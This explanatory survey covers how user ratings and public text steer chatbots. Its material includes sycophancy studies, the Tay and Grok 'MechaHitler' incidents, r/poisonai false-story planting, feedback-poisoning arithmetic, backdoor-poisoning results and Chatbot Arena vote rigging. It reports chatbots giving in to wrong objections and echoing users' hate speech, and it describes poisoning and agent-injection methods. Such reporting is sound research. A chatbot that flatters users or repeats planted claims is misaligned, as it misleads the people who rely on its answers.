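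Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly and then told it it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% afterwards. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly.

The preference data for OLMo 3 contained no examples of a model giving in like this. In about half of it, the preferred answers came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family. The large model gave better answers but was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections, and OLMo 3 learned both traits. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the resulting model almost never gave in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples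 had little effect, because the tendency was spread across the dataset.

Checking user ratings one by one may therefore not prevent sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found the same effect with KTO, which can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Users who consistently prefer one version of a chatbot for good reasons could pass on its bad habits too, even if they never reward those habits directly.

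Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families and found two separate behaviours. When a question included someone's claim about the answer, even models that had only been pre-trained moved towards the claim, and they moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source. When a user objected after the model had answered, those early models mostly kept to their answer, while every later version gave in more often.

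Yao and colleagues also separate how much a claim influences a model from how sure the model was initially. Suppose a model gives Venus a probability of 80% and Mercury 20%. Venus then leads by ln 4, or about 1.4, in log-odds. If the user says the answer is Mercury and this reduces the lead by 1, the model still answers Venus. A less certain model that started at 60% for Venus has a lead of only 0.4, so the same remark makes it switch to Mercury. If a study counts only changed answers, the second model will seem more sycophantic, although the remark influenced both equally. Later training tends to make models more certain, which can hide how easily a user influences them.

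These results are good evidence that ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy, but much weaker evidence that users' ratings are harmless, because the preferences used to train OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from language models. No study of this kind has followed a commercial chatbot through training on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### From agreeing with each user to one view for everyone

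A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user it is talking to, not necessarily with most of its users. It may tell one person that Mercury is the hottest planet and another that Venus is, depending on what each seems to think. Shapira and colleagues note that the bias they analyse favours the view expressed in each message rather than one side of a debate. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model also agreed with each user's politics, and it treated vulnerable users differently from everyone else.

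The same ratings can nevertheless lead a chatbot to adopt the majority's view when it can't tell what the user thinks. Suppose 60% of users believe the hottest planet is Mercury and 40% believe it is Venus. Each prefers the answer that matches their belief 90% of the time. If both answers were equally likely at the start, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 has these effects:

| What the user's message reveals | Raters who prefer Mercury | Reward difference | How often the model says Mercury |
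|---|---|---|---|
| The user thinks it is Mercury | 90% | 2.2 | almost always |
| The user thinks it is Venus | 10% | −2.2 | almost never |
| Nothing about the user's view | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |

In the first two rows the chatbot is sycophantic, and in the third it repeats the crowd's mistake. The ratings and the reward model are the same throughout, and only the wording of the question differs. If someone believes Venus is the hottest planet but asks which planet is hottest without mentioning that belief, the chatbot would say Mercury.

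People who have no opinion when they ask would weaken this effect. If half of those who asked neutrally had no opinion and were equally likely to prefer either answer, the model would say Mercury about 83% of the time instead of 96%.

Information about the user has the opposite effect in the third row, because the chatbot can use it to guess what the person believes and agree. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Memory may therefore make a chatbot less likely to pass on the majority's mistakes but more likely to reinforce the user's own.

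The majority's view can also spread when nearly all the ratings on a topic come from one side. Suppose 95 of every 100 rated conversations about UFOs come from people who believe in a government cover-up. A chatbot that agreed with every user would please all 100, and one that always asserted a cover-up would please 95. Both habits would earn almost the same ratings, so training could produce either. A chatbot that learned to always assert a cover-up would also do so to a sceptic or a curious child. If users were evenly split, asserting a cover-up would please only half of them, so training would favour agreeing with each user. Collecting ratings from both sides can therefore stop a chatbot from adopting one side's belief, but it doesn't stop sycophancy.

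This account of how beliefs spread is inferred from how reward models work, and none of these experiments tested it directly. Meta's experiment comes close to demonstrating it for manners. People who were ending a friendly chat gave heart reactions to farewells, and the trained model then said goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

A developer could look for the same spread in beliefs by asking each question three times, once as a believer, once as a sceptic and once without giving a view. If the answer follows the user's opinion, the model is sycophantic. If all three answers make the same false claim, and the model didn't make it before preference tuning, then training has probably taught the model to give everyone that view.

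## Chatbots that took up the views of a vocal crowd

Several chatbots have publicly repeated the views of a small, vocal group. A chatbot can do this without learning anything from the group, for example by copying a message, following an instruction to match people's tone, or summarising a web page that the group wrote.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Wednesday 23 March 2016. It was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, who could talk to it on Twitter and two messaging apps. CNNMoney reported that it picked up new language from these conversations. A few hours after the release, someone posted a link to Tay's Twitter account on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the post encouraged others to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic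 and antisemitic messages. Within a day Tay was tweeting praise for Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft took it offline on Thursday.

Microsoft apologised on Friday. It blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted to a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for it. PCWorld noted that the company did not explain exactly how the attack worked.

The simplest way to make Tay tweet something was to write "repeat after me", which made it tweet whatever the user said next. This required no learning, since the command worked the first time anyone tried it. Some users also tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, which is closer to sycophancy. Tay may also have stored the trolls' phrases and used them later with other people, which is the only one of these three behaviours that would mean the crowd had taught it something.

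Most of the evidence suggests that the offensive tweets came from the command. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes a search of Tay's tweets, which numbered more than 96,000, and concludes that many of the nastiest copied users. But Tay also posted some strange tweets without any command. In the best-known example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

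People disagree about what this tweet proves. The report on the 4chan post treats it as a sign that Tay had internalised the trolls' language. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post that blames the command, objects that nearly 100,000 tweets had yielded only a couple of illogical examples like this one. Tay could also have assembled the sentence from public data Microsoft collected before the release. Microsoft said it had filtered that data, but a filter against abuse wouldn't necessarily remove ordinary sentences about Hitler. Telling the two explanations apart would require Tay's answer to the same question before the trolls arrived, or a record of where the words came from.

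CNNMoney reported that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot, had 40 million users in China without trouble like Tay's. XiaoIce had a different audience, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that talking to the public was not enough to cause Tay's failure. Tay also faced a hostile group and had a command that let anyone write its tweets.

### Musk's request for "divisive facts"

In June 2025, Elon Musk publicly asked users of X, his social network, to help train Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He asked them to reply to him with "divisive facts", which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he planned to have the next version of Grok rewrite its training material, adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain the model on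 the result.

Many of the replies to Musk were false. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) found people claiming that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. The people who replied had chosen to answer Musk, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

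It is unknown whether xAI trained on any of these replies. Grok 4 came out on 9 July, less than three weeks after the request. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that xAI had not published system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training data and tests. Grok's answers can't settle the question either. According to an expert Czopek interviewed, xAI had already trained Grok partly on X posts, where misinformation is common. If Grok 4 had claimed that Michelle Obama is a man, the claim could have come from a reply to Musk, an older post or a live search.

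The evidence is better for another group that influenced Grok's training, the paid annotators xAI calls tutors. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a repost of a Business Insider investigation, drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In one training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The company itself decided which opinions its annotators should watch for, so this is not a case of public opinion steering a model.

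### Grok on 8 July 2025

X users can tag Grok in a discussion, and it replies in public. On 8 July 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts came after a troll account named Cindy Steinberg had described children who died in a Texas flood as "future fascists". Grok linked the surname to an antisemitic meme and, when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, named Hitler. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

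On Friday, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that passes instructions and posts to the model. The company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update was active for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives more of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update had brought back a set of old instructions. xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three passages as the main culprits. They told Grok:

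- to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and also made it reinforce whatever leaning users had already shown in the same thread, including hate speech. If people in a thread about planets had all mocked anyone who correctly named Venus as the hottest, the same instructions would have encouraged Grok to join in. Training on approval can produce similar sycophancy, but here written instructions caused it, and they affected Grok immediately.

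The company's explanation fits the timing. The old instructions went live late on 7 July, and staff noticed the bad posts the next morning. But xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. Czopek reports that xAI now told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". These new instructions had been in place for a few days at most, and could have combined with the old ones to produce the posts.

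We can't tell from Grok's later behaviour which of these causes mattered, because xAI removed the old code, withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect and, on 9 July, replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, all at about the same time. The best evidence for xAI's explanation is therefore its own ablations.

Musk gave two explanations. On 9 July, he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which matches xAI's account. Three days later, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt. He said there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the model itself.

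Both explanations can be true if the instructions triggered the posts and the training influenced their content. An instruction to match the tone of a thread contains no praise of Hitler, and whether a model follows it in a hateful thread depends on what the model has learned. Grok had learned partly from X. xAI is probably right that its model did not change overnight, but the training could still have played a part. Testing other companies' models with the same instructions and threads would help separate the effects of the instructions from those of the training.

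The crowd on X could therefore have influenced Grok through both the posts in threads it was replying to and older posts in its training data. Neither route involves users rating its answers. Engadget also reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting, and the posts in a thread explain those less well.

A few days after the incident, Grok 4 began answering "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. It has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme that had started with Grok 3's posts. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from xAI, which changed the chatbot's instructions again to fix the problem. Someone who saw only the answer might have assumed that users had trained the chatbot to call itself that.

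A single employee can have a wider effect than a crowd of users. In May 2025, Grok mentioned a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to its prompt, which applied to every conversation, so users didn't have to steer Grok toward the topic. Less than two months before the old instructions returned, the company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

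### Groups that plant false text

In 2026, some groups set out to feed chatbots false information. The most visible is r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that began in January. Its anonymous moderator told the Brazilian magazine Exame that he had created it only because he hated generative AI (*Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário*, 2026). Reports from mid-2026 put its membership at 34,000 to 46,000.

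Members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One claim was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after catching it from Vice President JD Vance. The story also appeared on WKNA49, a fake local news site. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the search engine DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature then presented it as fact, citing the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The company fixed the answer and planned further updates.

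Search Assist retrieved the false story from the web, and there is no sign that a model had learned anything. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that the feature scans the web for relevant content and generates a short answer from it. A security specialist quoted by Exame said the system had found a deliberate falsehood and summarised it without properly checking the source, rather than inventing the story itself.

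AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) quotes Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, who calls such attacks "pretty effective". The documented success of r/poisonai is more modest. It got one false story, since corrected, into a search engine with 0.67% of the world market, compared with Google's 91.25%. Exame also tested Google with "Dr. Poi Sonai", a character the group had invented as a pun on "Doctor Poison AI". Google's AI answer described him as a fictional, humorous character from an internet meme.

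The size of the forum is also a poor guide to how many people an attack needs. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing an article in which he ranked himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite Schneier's title, such a quick result almost certainly came from search rather than training. One person was enough because nobody else had written about the subject, so a search had nothing better to return. The rabies story had the same advantage, whereas a false claim about the Earth's shape would have to compete with millions of accurate pages.

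Companies use similar methods to sell products. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence both systems. Ford sees little difference in method between poisoning and a brand campaign aimed at AI answers.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how much one planted comment can affect AI agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved were pages where the public can post or edit text, such as Reddit threads. The same pages also came up repeatedly, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

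An attacker can therefore choose a page that agents often use and add a sentence to it, without knowing what anyone will ask. In one test, adding 12 words about a fictitious Austin restaurant to the search snippet of a Reddit post led an agent to recommend the restaurant. The table shows how often reports mentioned the attacker's chosen name when the search returned the altered text.

| Altered text | Reports that mentioned the name |
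|---|---|
| As few as 13 extra words in one search snippet | 38–51% |
| Extra words in several snippets | 42–62% |
| A passage making up at most 4% of a full Reddit thread | 30–53% |

Zhang and colleagues used software to change the search results before they reached the agent, instead of posting anything online, so the figures don't account for the chance that a moderator would delete the comment. They also couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents, which search from the companies' own servers. But 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent were to pages of this kind, so it may be vulnerable too. In a further test with 460 risky questions about supplements, altering one page led the reports to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. Excluding all such pages stops the attack but makes the reports worse.

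Other groups aim at the training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project started by people who work in AI. It asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately wrong information, so that AI companies' software will collect those pages for training. It is unclear whether this has affected any released model. Research described in ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* found that about 250 tampered documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Making a model express a belief to everyone is a different task, and may need many more documents if the belief contradicts the rest of the training text.

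### Why ratings are a different matter

In the cases where the route is known, people influenced the chatbot through text they wrote. Tay copied messages, Grok took its tone from surrounding posts, and Search Assist summarised web pages. Microsoft, xAI and DuckDuckGo did not blame ratings for any of this. Upvotes, which rate posts rather than chatbot answers, may have helped some planted Reddit posts rank higher in searches.

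Written text can introduce a claim that the chatbot would never have made on its own. A model trained before June 2026 had practically no chance of volunteering that Trump had died of rabies, but a web page could give it the story immediately. A group using only ratings couldn't reward that claim until the chatbot made it, and believers in a flat Earth face the same obstacle.

If a group planted a false claim through ratings, the damage could last longer than it did in the DuckDuckGo and xAI cases. DuckDuckGo corrected its answer and xAI deleted the old instructions, but a company whose model had learned a false claim from ratings would have to retrain it or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Ratings probably helped to change GPT-4o, which was widely used, but the users who gave them weren't working together. Hilel and colleagues have planted false claims through ratings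 alone, but only in a laboratory and in a small model.

A rating campaign against a commercial chatbot would also be hard to confirm. Anyone could trace the rabies story to a fake news site because Search Assist links to its sources, but a chatbot changed by ratings has no links to the people who gave them. Outsiders might notice that it had started to make a strange claim, but only the company could check whether a cluster of accounts had approved that claim before the last update. To be sure that those accounts' ratings had caused the change, the company would have to retrain the model without them. If it caught the ratings before training, it would have little reason to tell anyone. Public incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often groups attempt this, or whether one has succeeded.

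## How many false ratings it takes to change a model

Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim can approve answers that contain it, whatever they think of those answers. Researchers call this *feedback poisoning*. A group may coordinate to do it, or one person may use many accounts. The number of false ratings needed depends largely on how many honest people have rated answers to the same question and how much they agree.

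### The arithmetic of a contested question

Suppose 100 honest users choose between two answers about the hottest planet, and 60 choose Venus while 40 choose Mercury. Because the 40 honest ratings for Mercury already count in its favour, a group that wants Mercury to win needs to add only 21 false ratings to put it ahead by 61 to 60.

More generally, if there are H honest ratings and a share p of them favours the right answer, the wrong answer takes the lead once the number of false ratings exceeds

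(2p − 1) × H

As a share of all the ratings, honest and false together, this threshold is

1 − 1/(2p)

| Honest raters who choose the right answer | False ratings needed against 100 honest ones | Threshold as a share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 21 | 16.7% |
| 75% | 51 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 81 | 44.4% |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5% |

A group therefore needs no false ratings to make the wrong answer win if most honest raters already prefer it, few if they are closely divided, and nearly as many as everyone else combined if they mostly agree on the right answer.

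This calculation counts only ratings on the same question. Twenty-one ratings would be about 0.002% of the million examples Meta used to train its reward model, but they are 17% of the 121 ratings on the question about the hottest planet.

The model doesn't switch abruptly from one answer to the other at the threshold. The next table uses the earlier formula for training to the optimum, with β = 0.1, a starting model that gave both answers equally often, and no reward other than users' ratings.

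| False ratings added to 60 for Venus and 40 for Mercury | How often the trained model says Mercury |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 21 | 54% |
| 30 | 82% |
| 40 | 95% |

Ten false ratings don't change which answer is ahead, but they make the mistake about eight times as common.

The threshold is a poor guide for absurd claims because the starting model almost never makes them. Suppose 90 of 100 honest raters reject a flat-Earth answer that the old model gave once in a million times. Adding 81 false ratings puts that answer ahead in the ratings, but the trained model still gives it only about once in a million times. It takes 349 false ratings to make the model give it half the time, or about 9,000 if user feedback has a weight of 0.3 and the other scores are neutral.

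All these figures assume the reward model fits the ratings on one question exactly. A real reward model also generalises from other questions, so 21 ratings might have hardly any effect on it.

### Planting a claim through ratings alone

A group has to get the model to produce the false claim before anyone can approve it, even if there are no honest raters to outvote. In work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Hilel and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could do this.

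The attacker could only write messages and rate the replies. The method is to word a prompt so that the model sometimes makes the false claim and sometimes answers correctly, and then to approve only the false claim. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, because the model writes the false text itself. It was uncertain whether approval in such an artificial conversation would affect the answers other people get to ordinary questions.

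Hilel and colleagues built a training set of 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were false and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary feedback. They used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They tried to plant three kinds of content: facts about an invented animal, false financial news (such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day) and code that switches off a standard security check. They then tested the model by asking it to choose between a false answer and a sound one, and by asking it open questions.

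| Planted content | False option chosen in two-option tests | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | none |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | none |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% contained the flaw |

The range for the invented animal comes from two versions of the attack. Both results are less dramatic than they look, because a model guessing at random would choose the false option half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% shows that the ratings stopped the model from reliably rejecting the claim, but the model hadn't necessarily learned to assert it.

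Answers to the open-ended questions are closer to what users would see. For the invented animal and the false news, these answers did not change even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. In a preliminary run, 16% of the answers contained planted content when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, so a group would have to supply half of all the ratings to get this result.

The insecure code result is the most worrying, because 200 ratings were enough to change what the model wrote. Hilel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. This fits with how likely the model was to produce each output before the ratings, since code that skips the security check is presumably common in pre-training text, while the invented animal doesn't appear there at all.

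The main difficulty seems to be getting the effect to carry over from artificial conversations to ordinary ones. In another experiment, the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data as approved replies to ordinary questions, which a user can't do. With the same share of false ratings, the model gave the planted content in 93% of its open-ended answers.

The attack also worked less well with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Hilel and colleagues call the effect comparable to that of KTO, but their figures are much lower, at 11% in the two-option test (relative to the model before training) and 5% in open-ended answers. In all these experiments, the model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only for a loss of general ability would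 have missed the planted content.

### What the experiment left out

The clean ratings in the experiment came from a general collection of questions and answers, which would have contained little or nothing about the invented animal, so almost all the ratings on that subject were false. The experiment therefore measures how many false ratings it takes to overcome a model's pre-training when no honest users contradict them.

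Hilel and colleagues describe an attack by a single user, who has to leave hundreds of ratings. At Meta's average of one heart per thousand messages, someone would have to receive 200,000 answers to leave 200 hearts. The experiment had no checks on accounts, so it doesn't show whether a company would notice or accept so many ratings from one person.

The ratings also had more influence than they would in many commercial systems, because the researchers trained the model directly on them, without a separate score for accuracy or safety. They checked their results on a second model of about the same size, Qwen 2.5-7B.

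The researchers tried only the first step on GPT-5, a much larger model. When they asked it in the same way, it produced the false text about 43% of the time. Size and good training therefore don't stop an attacker from obtaining false text to approve. But the researchers couldn't retrain GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so they couldn't test whether the second step would work.

### Attackers with access to the data

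Earlier researchers assumed a more powerful attacker. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues studied what a dishonest annotator could do by reversing choices in a dataset of comparisons. Their method, RankPoison, searches the whole dataset for the reversals that would most advance a chosen goal while least damaging the model's other behaviour.

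The goal was to make a 7-billion-weight model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean one to 73% of the test prompts, compared with about half if the attack had done nothing. When the researchers reversed randomly selected comparisons instead, the figure was 57%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. RankPoison raised that share only to 9.9%, so careful selection made the attack both more effective and harder to notice. Ordinary users can't choose comparisons this way because they never see anyone else's ratings.

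Reversing a rating also has more effect than adding one, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 60 of 100 raters choose Venus and the rest choose Mercury, it takes 11 reversals to put Mercury ahead, compared with 21 added ratings. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for calculating the smallest number of reversals that would steer a reward model to a chosen target. The method can also reduce the number of reversals in an existing attack while producing the same reward model. Published figures for how many false ratings an attack needs may therefore be higher than the minimum.

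In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues added poisoned comparisons instead of reversing existing ones. Hilel and colleagues point out that such attacks usually assume the attacker controls both the question and the answer. PoisonBench, also from 2024, tested many models under attacks on preference data. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), PoisonBench found that a small increase in the poisoned share could have a disproportionately large effect.

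More recent results are mixed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO training in which 10% of the pairs were designed to teach models to be negative about AI whenever the subject came up. Both models tested became more likely to do this on new prompts, but the success rates were limited, even though both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs. Hilel and colleagues found a similar gap between the answer a model prefers when given two options and the answer it writes on its own.

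Theory also gives some reason to doubt that attacks are easy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis showing that an attacker who adds comparisons to a fixed dataset may need many of them to mislead training. The paper also notes that attacks through preferences are less direct than attacks on numerical rewards, because the attacker can say only which answer is better, and the effect on the final model is hard to predict.

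### Share or number

A large chatbot company may collect millions of ratings, but this protects it from a few hundred false ones only if the share of false ratings matters more than their number.

Research on pre-training suggests that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

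The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained finished models on further examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. The number of poisoned examples this took changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model they trained through OpenAI's public service.

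Hilel and colleagues report that the number of false ratings also mattered most. In two-option tests on financial news, 100 false ratings had a statistically significant effect. Even with 10,000 clean ratings, and a false-to-clean ratio the paper gives as 1 to 100, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. They think the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most of the clean ones are unrelated to the claim and so can't cancel them out.

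This explanation also shows why the result may not hold when clean data contradicts the attack instead of only diluting it. The trigger phrase in the pre-training study meant nothing anywhere else, so no clean document taught the model to respond to it differently. In the Llama experiment, the hundredfold increase was mainly in ordinary, harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues kept the number of examples in which the model refused a harmful request equal to the number of poisoned examples.

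Honest ratings on the same question contradict false ones. If 60% of honest raters choose Venus, a group needs 21 false ratings to put the other answer ahead against 100 honest ones, 2,001 against 10,000 and 200,001 against a million. That is always about 17% of all the ratings, so the number needed grows as the service does. The number needn't grow for a claim about an obscure company that no other user has asked about.

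Both answers can therefore be right, depending on the target. A company's size protects it best on popular questions where a clear majority of raters are well informed. It gives little protection on subjects that only the attackers rate, such as a new product or a local politician. But few users would ask about such a subject, so an attack on it would reach fewer people.

Companies may not train on every rating they collect, in which case collecting more ratings can give them more protection against false ones. Suppose a company collects 10 million ratings and trains on a random sample of one million. If a group submits 1,000 false ratings, about 100 of them end up in training. If the company later collects 100 million ratings but still samples one million, only about 10 of the group's 1,000 do. Souly and colleagues counted the poisoned documents that the model was trained on, whereas a group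 that rates answers can count only the ratings it has submitted.

A hidden trigger is also probably easier to plant than a false belief, because it conflicts with little the model has learned. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and they didn't test whether their triggers would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

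### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Leaderboards provide better evidence about attacks that honest people oppose. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, as developers do when they train a reward model on comparisons, but it scores whole chatbots instead of single answers. A high rank is valuable publicity, so a company could gain from false votes.

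To vote for a particular model, the attacker first has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that simple software could do this with over 95% accuracy for most models, using only the words in the answer. They then added false votes to a simulated copy of the leaderboard, built from past votes.

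| Change in a model's rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The model that rose from fifth to first had already taken part in about 47,700 votes, so the false votes equalled less than 7% of that total. Most of the work was in getting chances to vote, because the site picks models at random and the attacker had to send around 60 prompts each time to get the right one.

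*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this waste. A Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote can help the attacker's favourite even when it is cast between two other models. If the favourite is just behind a rival, for example, a vote against that rival in any comparison lowers the rival's score and may let the favourite overtake it.

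The researchers tested this on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. With 20,000 false votes, or about 1.2% of the total, six models rose by around ten places on average. When the attacker voted only if the favoured model appeared, they rose by about four. A few hundred false votes were sometimes enough to improve a model's rank. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place, but that is few compared with the 1.7 million votes already in the data.

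*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with a newer method that needs much less computation. In a public dataset of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models, fewer than 2,000 false votes could raise many models by two or three places. With up to 10,000 false votes, the largest gain was 15 places, or 20 with a slower method that recalculates the ranking after each vote. Models close to the top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more votes.

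Some of the attacks in that study used no false votes. The researchers added ten copies of a model that usually lost to their favourite but did better against the favourite's competitors. This raised the favourite by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven were more typical. The copies helped for the same reason that a bare "Venus" helped the explained Venus answer overtake Mercury in the earlier Borda count example.

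An attacker could also vote honestly but write every prompt in a language that the model they favour handles unusually well, which would make the prompts unrepresentative. Fleisig and colleagues could raise a model by up to 45 places by combining their methods.

These vote counts don't translate directly into the number of ratings needed to change a chatbot's answers. A change in a model's rank doesn't alter the model. To gain a place on a leaderboard, a model only has to overtake its nearest rival, which may have almost the same score, much as honest raters may be split 51 to 49 on a question. A leaderboard also combines votes on every subject, while a group that wants a chatbot to repeat one claim can concentrate on the few ratings that concern it.

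False votes can still reach training indirectly. Researchers have already trained models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, and the site has published many of its votes. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that if developers test new models with prompts from a manipulated leaderboard, the tests will favour models that resemble the attacker's.

All three teams worked on simulated copies, without the bot protection and voting limits that a real attacker would face. When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. The site was already adding a login and a test to tell people from bots.

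## Raters with a reason to misreport

Ratings can mislead a company even when nobody wants its chatbot to say anything false. Many users want the answers to change, perhaps to be shorter or more cautious, and may exaggerate how much they dislike the current ones. *Strategic rating* means misreporting one's preference to move the result towards what one really wants.

An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting. Such a rule keeps raters from gaining by exaggerating their preferences, but it doesn't protect against feedback poisoning. Suppose a prankster knows that Venus is the hottest planet but wants the chatbot to say Mercury. If the prankster rates that answer highly, they are reporting what they want, so the rating counts as honest in the theory of strategyproof rules.

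### Averages and medians

Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3 but suspects that the other two like it, so enters a 0.

| Ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 6 (honest) | 5 | 6 |
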